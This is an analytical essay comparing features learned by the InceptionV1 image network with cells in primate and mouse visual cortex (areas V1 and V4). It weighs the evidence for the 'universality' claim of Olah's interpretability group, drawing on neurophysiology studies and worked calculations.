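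The same restriction applies to cells in the brain, and the cat's cortex also has cells of both signs. Among simple cells with a narrow centre and equal flanks, Hubel and Wiesel counted 23 excited by light in the centre and 17 suppressed by it. The counts don't show that the cells work in pairs. Still, nobody designed InceptionV1 to learn filters of both signs, so the similarity passes Lindsay's test, which excludes engineered resemblances. But it is weak evidence about vision in particular, because any system that has to transmit signed quantities through units that cannot go below zero would benefit from the same arrangement.

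The second layer, conv2d1, combines the pairs. It uses 1×1 filters, so each of its neurons has just 64 weights, one for each neuron in conv2d0. A complex Gabor has positive weights from several Gabor filters with similar orientations and from both members of reciprocal pairs, so it responds to an edge whichever side is light. The group saw this as an early example of unioning over cases, the motif they also found in the dog-head pathways.

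Olah's group was right to compare these neurons only to "some" classic complex cells. The neurons tolerate some change in orientation because they combine filters at slightly different angles, whereas the cat's complex cells were as selective for orientation as its simple cells. A complex Gabor also pools both polarities from one position, while the complex cell Hubel and Wiesel drew pools one polarity from many positions.

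### What one reciprocal pair can do

The group wrote that the pairs have a second benefit. A single Gabor filter detects edges only at some offsets, and its negative "fills in holes". A grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave, shows how far this is true.

Suppose the grating matches the filter's angle and stripe width, and let *p* be its position, with 360 degrees for one full cycle of light and dark. In the ideal case, the filter's sum is cos *p*. After the ReLU, the neuron's activity is cos *p* where that is positive and zero elsewhere, so the neuron is inactive for half the cycle. The reciprocal neuron has the sum −cos *p* and is active in the other half. The two neurons' activities add up to |cos *p*|.

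This total is the same at 0 and 180 degrees, where light and dark stripes have changed places, so it no longer depends on polarity. But at 90 degrees it is zero. The border between a light and a dark stripe then runs through the middle of the filter, so the filter's two halves cancel, and reversing the sign of every weight still gives zero. The reciprocal filter therefore adds a response in the half of the cycle where the first filter had none, but the total still drops to zero at each point where the two halves of the cycle meet.

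A second pair, a quarter of a cycle away from the first, has a total of |sin p|, which is largest where the first pair's total, |cos p|, is zero. The sum of the two totals varies between 1 and 1.41, so it never falls to zero.

| Combination | p = 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gabor filter with ReLU | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reciprocal pair | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
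| Two pairs, a quarter-cycle apart | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Energy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network of ReLUs cannot square its inputs exactly, but it can come close to the energy model by adding more pairs. With three pairs spaced 60 degrees apart in phase, the total varies only between 1.73 and 2. Complex Gabors receive input from several Gabor filters, so some may work this way, depending on the phases of the filters with the largest weights.

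One reciprocal pair explains why a neuron responds equally to both polarities, but not why a complex cell keeps responding as a pattern moves across its receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel had set out to explain this continued response.

### Pooling before the second layer

InceptionV1 has another source of tolerance for position, the max pooling step that Szegedy and colleagues placed between conv2d0 and conv2d1. Each value that reaches conv2d1 is the strongest response that one filter gave in a three-by-three grid of positions. The filters in conv2d0 move two pixels at a time, so the grid spans four pixels horizontally and vertically.

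This is quite close to the 1962 scheme. The same filter, with the same orientation and polarity, is applied at several staggered positions, and the next stage responds if the filter matches at any of them. The main difference is that max pooling keeps only the largest response, whereas the hypothetical complex cell receives all of them.

Pooling also fills some of the holes that a reciprocal pair leaves. If the stripes are vertical and repeat every eight pixels, a step of two pixels is a quarter of a cycle, so when a filter gives zero at one position, it or its reciprocal gives a full response at the next. After pooling, the total for the pair varies between 1 and 2. Pooling doesn't fill the hole for finer stripes that repeat every four pixels, because a step of two pixels is then half a cycle, and a filter that gives zero at one position also gives zero at its neighbours.

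So InceptionV1 has both kinds of tolerance, for polarity and for position. The network learned to merge the two polarities, but its designers supplied most of the tolerance for position when they added the pooling layer, so finding that tolerance in the network is less surprising.

### How much of V1 the comparison covers

The comparison leaves out much about both networks and the cortex. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers have argued that many of the filters networks learn in their first layer have no known counterpart in the cortex.

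The comparison is less clear for the colour-contrast detectors. Their outputs may resemble those of double-opponent cells in V1, which compare opposed colours, such as red and green, across neighbouring parts of the image, but the steps that produce them differ. As Mély and Serre describe the pathway, earlier stages sort colour into red against green and blue against yellow before it reaches V1, and their model of a double-opponent cell needs a further stage after that. InceptionV1 starts from raw red, green and blue values and does all of this in one step.

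The ordinary Gabor function covers only shape and local contrast, as Mély and Serre point out. V1 also handles motion and depth. Hubel and Wiesel found that both eyes influenced 84% of their cells, and they studied half of their simple cells mainly with moving patterns because the cells responded so well to movement. InceptionV1 receives one still picture from one viewpoint, so it could not have learned a counterpart to these properties, however well its filters matched.

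Bruno Olshausen and David Field went further in 2005, arguing that the standard account, with its simple and complex cells, covers only a small part of what V1 does. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, a later modelling study, cites them as evidence that many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex, and that the classical models often fail to predict how those neurons respond to natural images. If they are right, finding Gabors and complex Gabors in a network shows that it resembles the best-described part of V1, which may not be the largest part.

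In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) showed two awake monkeys 1,450 natural photographs, along with artificial textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. They recorded 262 neurons in V1 and kept the 166 that responded most reliably. They then compared how much of each neuron's response to new images several models could predict, leaving aside random variation from trial to trial.

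| Model | Share of explainable variation predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| First layer of VGG-19, a trained image classifier | 31% |
| Gabor filters with energy terms | 45.6% |
| Network trained directly on the recordings | 49.8% |
| Fifth of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers | 51.6% |

The single-filter model, which is roughly the textbook simple cell, did badly, and an intermediate layer of VGG-19 did best. Cadena and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists should stop thinking of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters, because V1 seems to be several nonlinear steps away from the image. This would imply that the best match to V1 in InceptionV1 lies deeper than the two layers that contain the Gabors and complex Gabors.

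That inference needs some care, because the first filters of VGG-19 cover only three by three pixels, which is too small for a proper Gabor, while those of InceptionV1 cover seven by seven. VGG-19 therefore needs several layers to build what InceptionV1 can learn in one. It is better to compare layers by the size of the image patch behind each response. In the experiment's best layer this works out to about 24 pixels, and the nearest of InceptionV1's early layers is conv2d2, at 19. In conv2d2, Olah's group found detectors for longer lines, corners and very small curves, the first steps towards the curve detectors of later layers. The best layer also depends on the size of the input images. It shifted when Cadena and colleagues rescaled them, although no other combination of layer and scale beat the original one.

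The results also support the Gabor account more than the conclusion suggests. Gabor filters with energy terms came within six percentage points of the best model and predicted nearly three times as much as the single filter. Something like a complex cell therefore explains much of how V1 cells respond. Even the best model left almost half of the explainable variation unexplained, so the experiment shows that the old account is incomplete but not what should replace it. Cadena and colleagues suspected a mechanism that most cells share, perhaps normalization, in which the activity of surrounding cells scales down each cell's response.

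*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* presents models of V1 in mice and monkeys that have only two layers, based in part on 14,504 mouse neurons with reliable responses. The best linear description of those neurons was Gabor-like. This is compatible with the monkey experiment, because a cell's best single filter can be a Gabor even if the cell also responds in many ways that the filter does not predict.

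A good prediction is also weak evidence that individual neurons match. The model based on VGG-19 predicted each V1 cell from a small number of the layer's 256 channels, and on average 20 of them carried 82% of the weight. It therefore combined channels, whereas Olah's group compared single neurons in the network with single types of cell. The monkey experiment supports the looser claim that a small set of channels together can partly imitate a V1 cell.

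### Two classes or a continuum

The comparison with complex cells assumes that they are a distinct type. Hubel and Wiesel were less sure of their categories than many later researchers. They avoided a rigid classification, reported that they kept finding new varieties, and warned that some cells they had called simple might have shown complex properties if studied further.

Physiologists now often sort cells with a drifting grating. They measure how strongly the response rises and falls in time with the passing stripes and divide this by the average response. Cells with a ratio above 1 are classed as simple, and those below 1 as complex. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* applied this rule to 37 cells in the cat's area 18, which borders V1, and found 20 simple cells and 17 complex ones. The ratios formed two clear peaks with few cells between them.

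The ratio itself helps to produce the two peaks, so they do not by themselves show that there are two kinds of cell. Because firing cannot drop below zero, the ratio can never exceed 2. A cell that is active for half of each cycle scores 1.57, and every cell that is active for less than half falls between 1.57 and 2. The ratio therefore squeezes a wide range of cells into a narrow band, and a peak there would not be surprising even if the underlying property varied smoothly.

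Cadena and colleagues placed each V1 cell on a continuous scale from complex (0) to simple (1), based on how their model of the cell responded to Gabor patches at different phases. For comparison, they treated the top 16% as simple and the bottom 28% as complex, which left more than half of the cells in between. They chose these cut-offs and did not test whether the cells form one group or two, and the percentages describe models of the cells rather than the cells themselves. The deep networks' advantage over the Gabor filters was about the same along the whole scale, so the Gabor account is incomplete for both simple and complex cells, wherever the line between them is drawn.

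In the network, a single Gabor filter with a ReLU scores 1.57 on the physiologists' ratio and counts as simple. A reciprocal pair scores 0, the most complex score possible, even though its response, |cos p|, drops to zero twice in every cycle. The ratio misses these drops because it measures only changes that happen once per cycle. Someone who tested complex Gabors with the standard criterion alone would wrongly conclude that they match complex cells perfectly.

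The two members of a pair can also have different weights. If a neuron in conv2d1 gave one Gabor a weight of 1 and its reciprocal a weight of 0.22, it would score almost exactly 1, the border between the two classes. Training can produce any values in between, so there's no particular reason to expect two separate kinds of neuron in this layer. Whether a neuron is a complex Gabor is then a matter of degree, and the same may be true of whether a cell is complex.

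### The use of a partial match

A defender of the comparison can accept most of this and reply that it doesn't have to be complete to be useful. History supports this reply. Hubel and Wiesel's scheme was a guess about wiring they could not observe, it ignored polarity, and it covered only some V1 cells. It still gave Fukushima the plan for the Neocognitron, which shaped the convolutional networks that followed.

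The comparison also suggests experiments that would take only an afternoon. One could show conv2d1 the same Gabor patches that Cadena and colleagues used, vary the phase, and plot the response of each complex Gabor. If a neuron relies on a single reciprocal pair, its response should dip twice per cycle, and the dips should be deepest for fine stripes, where pooling can't compensate. If it combines several phases, the response should be nearly flat, as in the energy model. One could then delete the weights from one member of a pair and see whether the neuron starts to respond more strongly to one polarity.

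The reply is less persuasive when someone reasons from the network to the brain. InceptionV1 merges filters of opposite sign, which is one way to make responses insensitive to polarity. To learn whether the cortex uses the same method, physiologists would have to identify the simple cells that feed a complex cell and record their polarities and phases.

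## Curve detectors, area V4 and the claim that brains and networks share features

Hardly anyone disputes that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters in their first layer. Olah and colleagues began their case for universality here, suggesting that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for different networks to learn the same ones and connect them in the same ways. This argument makes universality plausible but doesn't prove it. First-layer filters work directly on pixels, and small striped patches are useful for almost any task with photographs, so the first layer is where one would most expect networks to learn the same features.

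### Four claims under one name

"Universality" can refer to four claims, and the thread offered very different amounts of evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence in the thread |
|---|---|
| Different networks learn the same features | Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, with similar neurons in networks trained on photographs of places |
| Different networks learn the same circuits | An analysis of how four networks build high-low frequency detectors |
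| Brains contain the same features | References to earlier research on curve-selective cells, and a suggestion that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors |
| Brains contain the same circuits | No direct evidence |

Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks, but they pointed out that correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies could also be highly correlated. A convincing study would describe several features in detail, show that those exact features form in many networks, and show that the same weights connect them over several layers.

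The thread came closest to this with high-low frequency detectors. These respond to a fine pattern on one side of their receptive field and a coarse or blurred one on the other, and each detector is tuned to its own angle.

InceptionV1 has 15 of these detectors among the 256 neurons of mixed3a. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, similar neurons form in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. To compare the circuits as well, the article's authors split the weights that lead into the detectors into two parts. If W is the weight from earlier neuron *i* at position (*u*, *v*), they looked for an approximation of the form

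Wᵢ(u, v) ≈ hᵢ · H(u, v) + lᵢ · L(u, v)

where h and l are lists with one non-negative number for each earlier neuron, and H and L are small maps that can contain both positive and negative numbers. All the detectors in a network share the two lists, but each has its own pair of maps. In InceptionV1, the earlier neurons with large numbers in one list respond to fine textures at almost any orientation, and those in the other list respond to coarse ones. The two maps are nearly opposites, so wherever fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it. The authors found the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

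The method always returns two parts because it looks for two, but it doesn't force one to be fine and the other coarse, or the maps to oppose each other, so the agreement between the networks is informative. Similar parts also appeared in networks without InceptionV1's 1×1 filters, which squeeze the weights into a few channels before the 3×3 filters combine them. That step resembles the approximation above and might otherwise have explained the result.

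This is decent evidence that several networks share one small circuit. It falls far short of showing universality in general, because all these networks are convolutional and learned to classify photographs. The researchers expected that one could invent a dataset on which the detectors would not form, and in the version of AlexNet trained on places they found only "candidate" detectors, at three orientations. Two recurring families also don't show what share of a network's features recur, and Olah and colleagues left open whether these families were exceptional or typical.

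### Curves in V4

Neuroscientists had described curve-selective cells well before the thread, mostly in V4. The standard study is *Shape Representation in Area V4* (2001) by Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor, who recorded from macaque monkeys. They showed the monkeys 51 simple closed shapes, such as discs, teardrops and blobs with points and hollows, at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images.

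Many of the cells responded to a certain curvature at a certain place on the outline. Pasupathy and Connor described this with a model that Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, later used on a network. For a piece of outline with curvature *c*, lying in direction *a* from the centre of the shape, the model gives a response proportional to

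exp( −(c − c₀)² / 2σ_c² ) · exp( −(a − a₀)² / 2σ_a² )

Curvature runs from −1 for a hollow to +1 for a sharp point. The cell's preferred curvature is c₀ and its preferred direction is a₀. The two σ values set how quickly the response falls as a shape departs from these preferences. One V4 cell had c₀ = 1, a₀ = 180° and σ_a = 23°, so it preferred a sharp point on the left of the shape. If the point is 45° further around the shape, the model predicts about 15% of the full response. For this cell, the correlation between the model's predictions and the recorded responses was 0.76.

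Olah's group described the ten curve detectors in mixed3b in a similar way. When they rotated images, each neuron's response followed a roughly bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. The most effective drawings of curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. One author also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for a single neuron, without seeing how strongly it had responded. That neuron was active for about 11% of image patches, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activity, and the group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They later found faint curves in some of the images he had labelled as unrelated.

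Both InceptionV1 and area V4 have units that respond to curves, each with its own preferred angle, and nobody designed the network to have them. But the units represent slightly different properties. A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to an arc at a certain orientation. In the V4 model, a unit's response also depends on which side of the arc the object is on and where the arc lies relative to the object's centre.

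A U-shaped arc can be the underside of a ball or the hollow of a bowl. In Pasupathy and Connor's model, the underside of the ball is a convex piece at the bottom of the shape, while the hollow is a concave piece at the top, so a cell that responds strongly to one should respond weakly to the other. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond more strongly when the colour differs across the curve, but it matters little which colours these are or whether the shape is filled, so the same detector would probably respond to both the ball and the bowl. Anyone with the weights could test this with a few dozen drawings.

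InceptionV1's curve detectors and V4 cells also differ in the range of shapes they respond to. The curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii and respond partially to straight edges, but not strongly to sharp corners. Many V4 cells prefer sharp points. Jiang, Li and Tang, in *Discrete neural clusters encode orientation, curvature and corners in macaque V4* (2019), imaged many cells at once and found that cells for curves and cells for corners formed separate clusters. The network's curve detectors therefore have a plausible counterpart in part of V4, but they are not a model of the whole area.

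Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and several other networks are slightly excited by short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. At least one cell in macaque V4 may share this unexpected property. When other researchers searched for the image that best excited the cell, one of the best was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. Olah's group called this weak evidence, which is fair because it comes from one cell. The group also had several explanations for the combing in networks (wheel spokes, the marks on clock faces, a convenient way of wiring the detector) but could not yet choose between them.

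### The V4 shapes in AlexNet

Two years before the thread began, Pospisil and colleagues had made a more direct comparison, using AlexNet instead of InceptionV1. They showed AlexNet the same 362 shapes, in white on black and 32 pixels wide, and fitted the curvature model to each unit as if it were a recorded cell. Convolution repeats every unit across the image, so they needed only one copy of each, which left 22,096 units. They excluded units that responded to too few or too many of the shapes to be comparable with V4.

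Many units fitted the model about as well as V4 cells did. From the second layer onwards, the typical unit had a somewhat higher correlation with the model than the typical cell among the 109 from the 2001 study. This comparison favours the network because cells' responses, unlike units', vary from trial to trial. After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this noise, the typical correlation was higher in V4 than in any layer of the network.

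Two controls show that the method alone does not explain the fits. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07. When they gave the network random weights, about 14% of units still had correlations above 0.5, but none reached the upper range of the trained network or of V4. The architecture alone therefore produces some apparent curvature tuning, but the best examples appear only with training.

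The match between AlexNet units and V4 cells was worse when the shapes moved. A V4 cell that prefers a point on the left of a shape still prefers it when the whole shape shifts a little within the receptive field. One unit in AlexNet's second layer fitted the curvature model very well, with a correlation of 0.78, and seemed to prefer sharp points at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, it still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but to different shapes, and the correlation with its original preferences was close to zero. Photographs showed that this was because the unit responded to lines at a certain angle. Another unit in the same layer responded as strongly to the pattern on a bedspread as to the edge of an object.

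Pospisil and colleagues scored each unit for this kind of stability, from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with those of 39 V4 cells. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers were as stable as the typical V4 cell. With random weights, those layers largely lost their stability. This is surprising because engineers chose convolution and pooling to produce it. By Lindsay's rule about resemblances that nobody engineered, this one counts in the network's favour.

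The evidence from AlexNet is less encouraging for the curve detectors in mixed3b. They come one stage after the high-low frequency detectors, which the thread matched to detectors in AlexNet's second layer. Units in that layer responded to lines and textures anywhere, and units that responded to parts of an object's outline became common only from the third layer on. The curve detectors may fall on either side of that transition, and only a test with shifted shapes would show which.

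The deepest layers raise a different problem, because a unit there can respond to shapes much as a V4 cell does and still be a detector for a particular object. In the final layer, each unit stands for one category of photograph, and the ten units that most resembled V4 cells included those for red wolves, ping-pong balls and bathing caps. The wolf unit's preferred shapes had points at the top, presumably because wolves have pointed ears. But for the top units in that layer, the best photograph produced more than eight times the response of the best shape, so shape was only part of what drove them. Olah and colleagues' worry about confusing fur with dogs also applies to comparisons with brains.

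Finally, Pospisil and colleagues compared how well the best single AlexNet unit and the curvature formula predicted each V4 cell's responses, using responses left out of the fitting. The formula did better for 56 cells and the network for 53, but only 21 of the differences were statistically significant. After the researchers subtracted what the formula explained, much less remained for the network to predict (a median correlation of 0.29, against 0.47 for the formula on the original responses), so the two were mostly capturing the same thing about each cell.

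### What a high score can show

Most studies that compare networks with the brain use a more generous procedure. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network. They then predict a cell's response to image *s* from a weighted sum of many units in one layer,

ŷ(s) = b + Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(s)

and choose the weights w on some of the images. The score is the correlation between prediction and recording on the remaining images, usually divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings would allow. A perfect model scores 1. Cadena and colleagues used a version of this procedure for V1.

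The classic result of this kind is *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), by Yamins and colleagues. They compared many networks and found that the ones that recognised objects better also tended to better predict the responses of cells in inferotemporal cortex, although nobody had trained them on neural recordings. Their best model explained about half of the variation that any model could have explained. For several years this encouraged the hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by improving their classifiers.

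In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) compared more than 600 networks of different sizes. As networks grew and were trained on more images, their behaviour in recognising objects kept getting closer to people's, but their ability to predict the activity of recorded neurons levelled off. If every good vision system ended up with the brain's features, as the strongest form of universality holds, we would expect both to improve together.

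In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) object to the scores themselves. A high score shows that something in the network varies with the cell's responses over a particular set of images, but not what that something is, because ordinary photographs don't separate the possible causes.

Suppose a cell responds to roundness, a network unit responds to smoothness, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.8 in a collection of photographs. The unit will then explain 64% of the variation in the cell's response. It will do just as well on new photographs from the same collection, so testing on held-out images will not reveal that the cell and the unit respond to different properties. Testing on rough balls and smooth cubes would, because roundness and smoothness would no longer be correlated and the prediction would fail.

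Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run this second kind of experiment, varying one property at a time to test a hypothesis. Psychologists have run many of these, and the paper argues that deep networks account for almost none of the results. For instance, networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture, while people go by shape.

The V4 comparison gives the objection some support. The curvature formula starts from the outline of a shape and has no layers or training, while AlexNet starts from pixels. They predicted the same cells about equally well, so at least one of them predicted well by a method the cells don't use. But Pasupathy and Connor designed their shapes to vary curvature and position, so their test is closer to what Bowers and colleagues ask for than a score on photographs.

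Many researchers replied in the same journal. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* that a failed experiment refutes only the network tested. Researchers can change the architecture, the training images or the task and try again. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) wanted the psychological findings turned into shared tests that could be run on any model, and critics to offer rival models that also work on actual images.

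These are good reasons to keep using networks as models. They give less support to the claim that networks and brains share features, because someone can accept both replies and still doubt that a high score identifies what the two have in common. Curves raise a further difficulty because neuroscientists found the cells first, and the group modelled its drawings of curves on experiments in V4. Anyone looking for matches between thousands of network features and decades of physiology is bound to find a few.

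### From the network to the mouse

A prediction avoids this difficulty because the researcher has to name the feature before anyone finds it in an animal. Olah and colleagues wrote that such a prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if it came true. Neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as the candidate.

The best evidence so far comes from mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked how much an image can change while a V1 cell keeps responding to it. They recorded thousands of cells while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a small convolutional network to predict each cell's responses. On photographs not used in training, the network's median score was 0.71 across 33,714 cells.

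For each cell, the researchers then used the model to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the predicted response to the cell's best image. This procedure gives nearly identical Gabor patches for a textbook simple cell, and Gabor patches with different phases for a textbook complex cell. Some mouse cells resembled one of these types, but many had a receptive field with two parts. One part contained the same pattern in all 20 images, and the other contained a single texture shifted by different amounts.

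Ding and colleagues then tested the images in the same animals. In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, a little below the predicted 85%. The researchers also built images with one fixed part and one part cut at random from a texture, and these produced 86% as much response as the originals. Images made from texture alone produced only 31%. Recordings with electrodes, which don't depend on the imaging method, gave similar results.

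The link to high-low frequency detectors is that the sliding texture was finer than the fixed pattern in about 77% of the cells. To test whether this could help a mouse find the edges of objects, the researchers took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. In the model, 99.1% of cells responded most to an image with a border. The border was a change in stripe width for 39.2% of cells, a change in angle for 21.6%, and both for 38.3%. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single set of stripes with no border, so the result doesn't come from the choice of images alone.

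Andreas Tolias, the study's corresponding author, said in a University of Göttingen press release that these are "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". InceptionV1 appears to use its detectors in a similar way. Eight of the 20 neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to these detectors help detect boundaries, and those eight generally ignore which side has the finer texture.

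The resemblance is real but fairly loose, as a closer comparison shows.

| | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part cells in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine textures at almost any orientation | Any piece of one preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Coarse textures at almost any orientation | One particular pattern |
| How common | 15 of 256 neurons in mixed3a | Finer texture in the sliding part for about 77% of 1,200 sampled cells |
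| Location | The fourth of five early stages | The first area of visual cortex |

The most important difference is on the coarse side. Both halves of the network's detector accept a range of textures, but in the mouse, replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the recorded response to 55%. A preprint of the same study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), also reports a test of images in which both parts were sliding textures, roughly the study's closest match to a high-low frequency detector. These images produced only 69% of the response that the two-part recipe did. That figure and the results with the striped birds come from the model, not from the animals.

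The proportions of cells are also hard to reconcile. In InceptionV1, high-low frequency detectors are a small, specialised family. If three quarters of the cells in mouse V1 have the same bias, it may be a general property of the area that cells have in addition to their other preferences. A network could also have a weak bias of this kind across many neurons, and a survey that sorted neurons into families would miss it.

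It is unclear how much credit the prediction deserves. The 2020 suggestion named no species, brain area or proportion of cells, so a wide range of findings could have satisfied it. Ding and colleagues did not set out to test it, and they mention the likeness only when they discuss their results. One co-author, Sophia Sanborn, was among the neuroscientists whom Olah and colleagues had thanked for discussing links between the two fields, so she probably knew of the idea. This is unlikely to have influenced the finding, because the procedure starts from each cell's best image and selects only for variety and a strong response, not for differences in texture specifically.

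Ding and colleagues made this claim more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this, and in the discussion they suggest only that the two-part structure with its bias "may be a common feature" of both. The weaker wording fits the data better. The data also come from mice, whose V1 differs in important ways from that of primates, and the researchers would like to see the same experiment in monkeys.

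None of this addresses whether the network and the mouse share a circuit. In the thread's account of the network, fine-texture neurons excite one side of the detector and coarse-texture neurons excite the other, and each group inhibits the side it doesn't excite. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from the visual cortex of one mouse with an electron microscopy reconstruction of the same tissue. They traced 706 connected pairs of cells from 19 sending cells and found that the receiving cell usually tolerated more variety in its images than the sender. The average increase was 0.16 on a scale where a simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell 1, compared with 0.14 for pairs of cells that ran close together without connecting. The difference is small and concerns tolerance in general. The researchers hope that more complete reconstructions will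 show how several inputs together produce the two parts of a single cell's receptive field.

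## Specialized branches and specialized brain areas

The circuits compared so far involve a handful of neurons each. In *Branch Specialization*, Olah's group looked for larger structures that might correspond to an organ or a brain region. A network has branches when a layer splits into parts that process the image in parallel, without access to one another's results, until a later layer joins them. A neuron's position in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the channels along with their weights leaves the network unchanged, but it matters which branch a neuron is in. The group found that neurons for related features tend to gather in the same branch.

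The earliest known example of specialized branches is AlexNet. Its designers trained it on two graphics processors and, for efficiency, divided its first two layers into halves that couldn't communicate. After training, the first layer had black-and-white Gabor filters in one half and detectors for broad patches of colour in the other. Retraining AlexNet produces the same specialization, as does dividing the first layers of other architectures or training on photographs of places.

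The evidence is weaker in AlexNet's later layers, where the group saw dozens of small clusters instead of one clean division. They admitted that the clusters might be patterns in noise. They found the clearest examples in branches that hold only a small part of a layer.

### Counting neurons in InceptionV1

The group focused on the branch with 5×5 filters in InceptionV1's Inception modules. In mixed3a, this branch holds 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that detect whether part of an image is in colour or black and white. In mixed3b, it holds 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes.

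The group put the probability of these results arising by chance at less than 1 in 10⁸ and less than 1 in 10²⁰. To check the first figure, suppose the nine neurons had been placed at random. The first has 32 chances in 256 of landing in the branch. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in the branch, and so on:

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

For the curve features, the same reasoning gives

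(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³

The same researchers had defined the groups of features, and they don't report sorting the neurons without knowing their branches. A borderline neuron is easier to call curve-related when others in its branch are. But a few mistakes would hardly matter, because even if the researchers had overlooked five curve neurons in other branches, the probability of finding at least 30 of the 35 in this one by chance would still be below 1 in 10¹⁵.

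A more serious limitation is that the calculation treats every neuron as an independent draw. Many of the 30 are rotated copies of one another, so whatever puts one in a branch probably puts the rest there too. The tiny probabilities rule out random placement but don't show what caused it.

One possible cause is filter size. The 5×5 branch has the widest filters in its layer, which may suit curves. The group replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, so if size explained everything, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is a good reply, but the larger curves of mixed3b may still need wide filters while something else determines where the colour detectors form.

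The group also described the 5×5 branches as the smallest. This isn't quite right by the sizes in Szegedy and colleagues' paper, where the pooling branch has as many neurons as the 5×5 branch in mixed3a and fewer in mixed3b. AlexNet is the cleaner example because its two halves had the same size and the same filters.

### A division without branches

Olah's group suspected that branches only expose a division that forms anyway. To test this, they took versions of InceptionV1 and examined the weights between the first two layers, which have no branches. These weights make a table with a row for each first-layer neuron and a column for each second-layer neuron. The group ignored the signs, because they wanted to know which neurons are strongly connected, whether by excitation or inhibition. They then used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns:

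|Wᵢⱼ| = σ₁ u₁(i) v₁(j) + σ₂ u₂(i) v₂(j) + …

Each pattern gives a score u to every first-layer neuron and a score v to every second-layer neuron. It adds to the strength of the connection between two neurons when their scores have the same sign and subtracts from it when the signs differ. The number σ sets the size of each pattern, and the largest pattern comes first.

Suppose each layer had two colour neurons and two black-and-white ones, with weights of 1 between neurons of the same kind and 0.1 between neurons of different kinds. The table of these weights is exactly the sum of two patterns. The first has σ = 2.2 and gives every neuron the same score, so it represents the average strength of the weights. The second has σ = 1.8 and gives the colour neurons a score of ½ and the black-and-white neurons −½, so it represents the division between the two kinds.

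In this example, the division appears in the second pattern. In general, the first pattern of a table with no negative entries can't give two groups opposite signs. The researchers reported colour as the first factor, so they had probably subtracted an average beforehand. Their contribution notes call the analysis "weight PCA", and principal component analysis normally includes this subtraction.

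Colour was the largest factor whether the network was trained on ImageNet or on photographs of places. The second largest seemed to be frequency, meaning how fine or coarse a pattern is. Nothing in the method refers to colour, so the result suggests that colour neurons and black-and-white neurons tend to connect to different neurons. It doesn't show how sharp the division is, because a decomposition always has a largest factor, and a gradual trend can produce one as well as two separate groups can.

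From the frequency result, the group predicted that splitting the first layer into four branches would make the branches differ in frequency as well as colour. They trained a small network of this kind and got a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black and white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch. They said only that the prediction "may be true", which is fair given that they tested one small network.

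The group suggested, as an intuition, that a feedback loop brings related features together in the same branch. If the first half of a branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors, the second half can build colour features more easily, which makes further colour detectors in the first half more useful. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) described the existing observations as qualitative and analysed the role of gradient descent, the usual training method, in specialization. In its experiments, branched networks that generate images of animals separated the images into channels such as fur, whiskers and spots.

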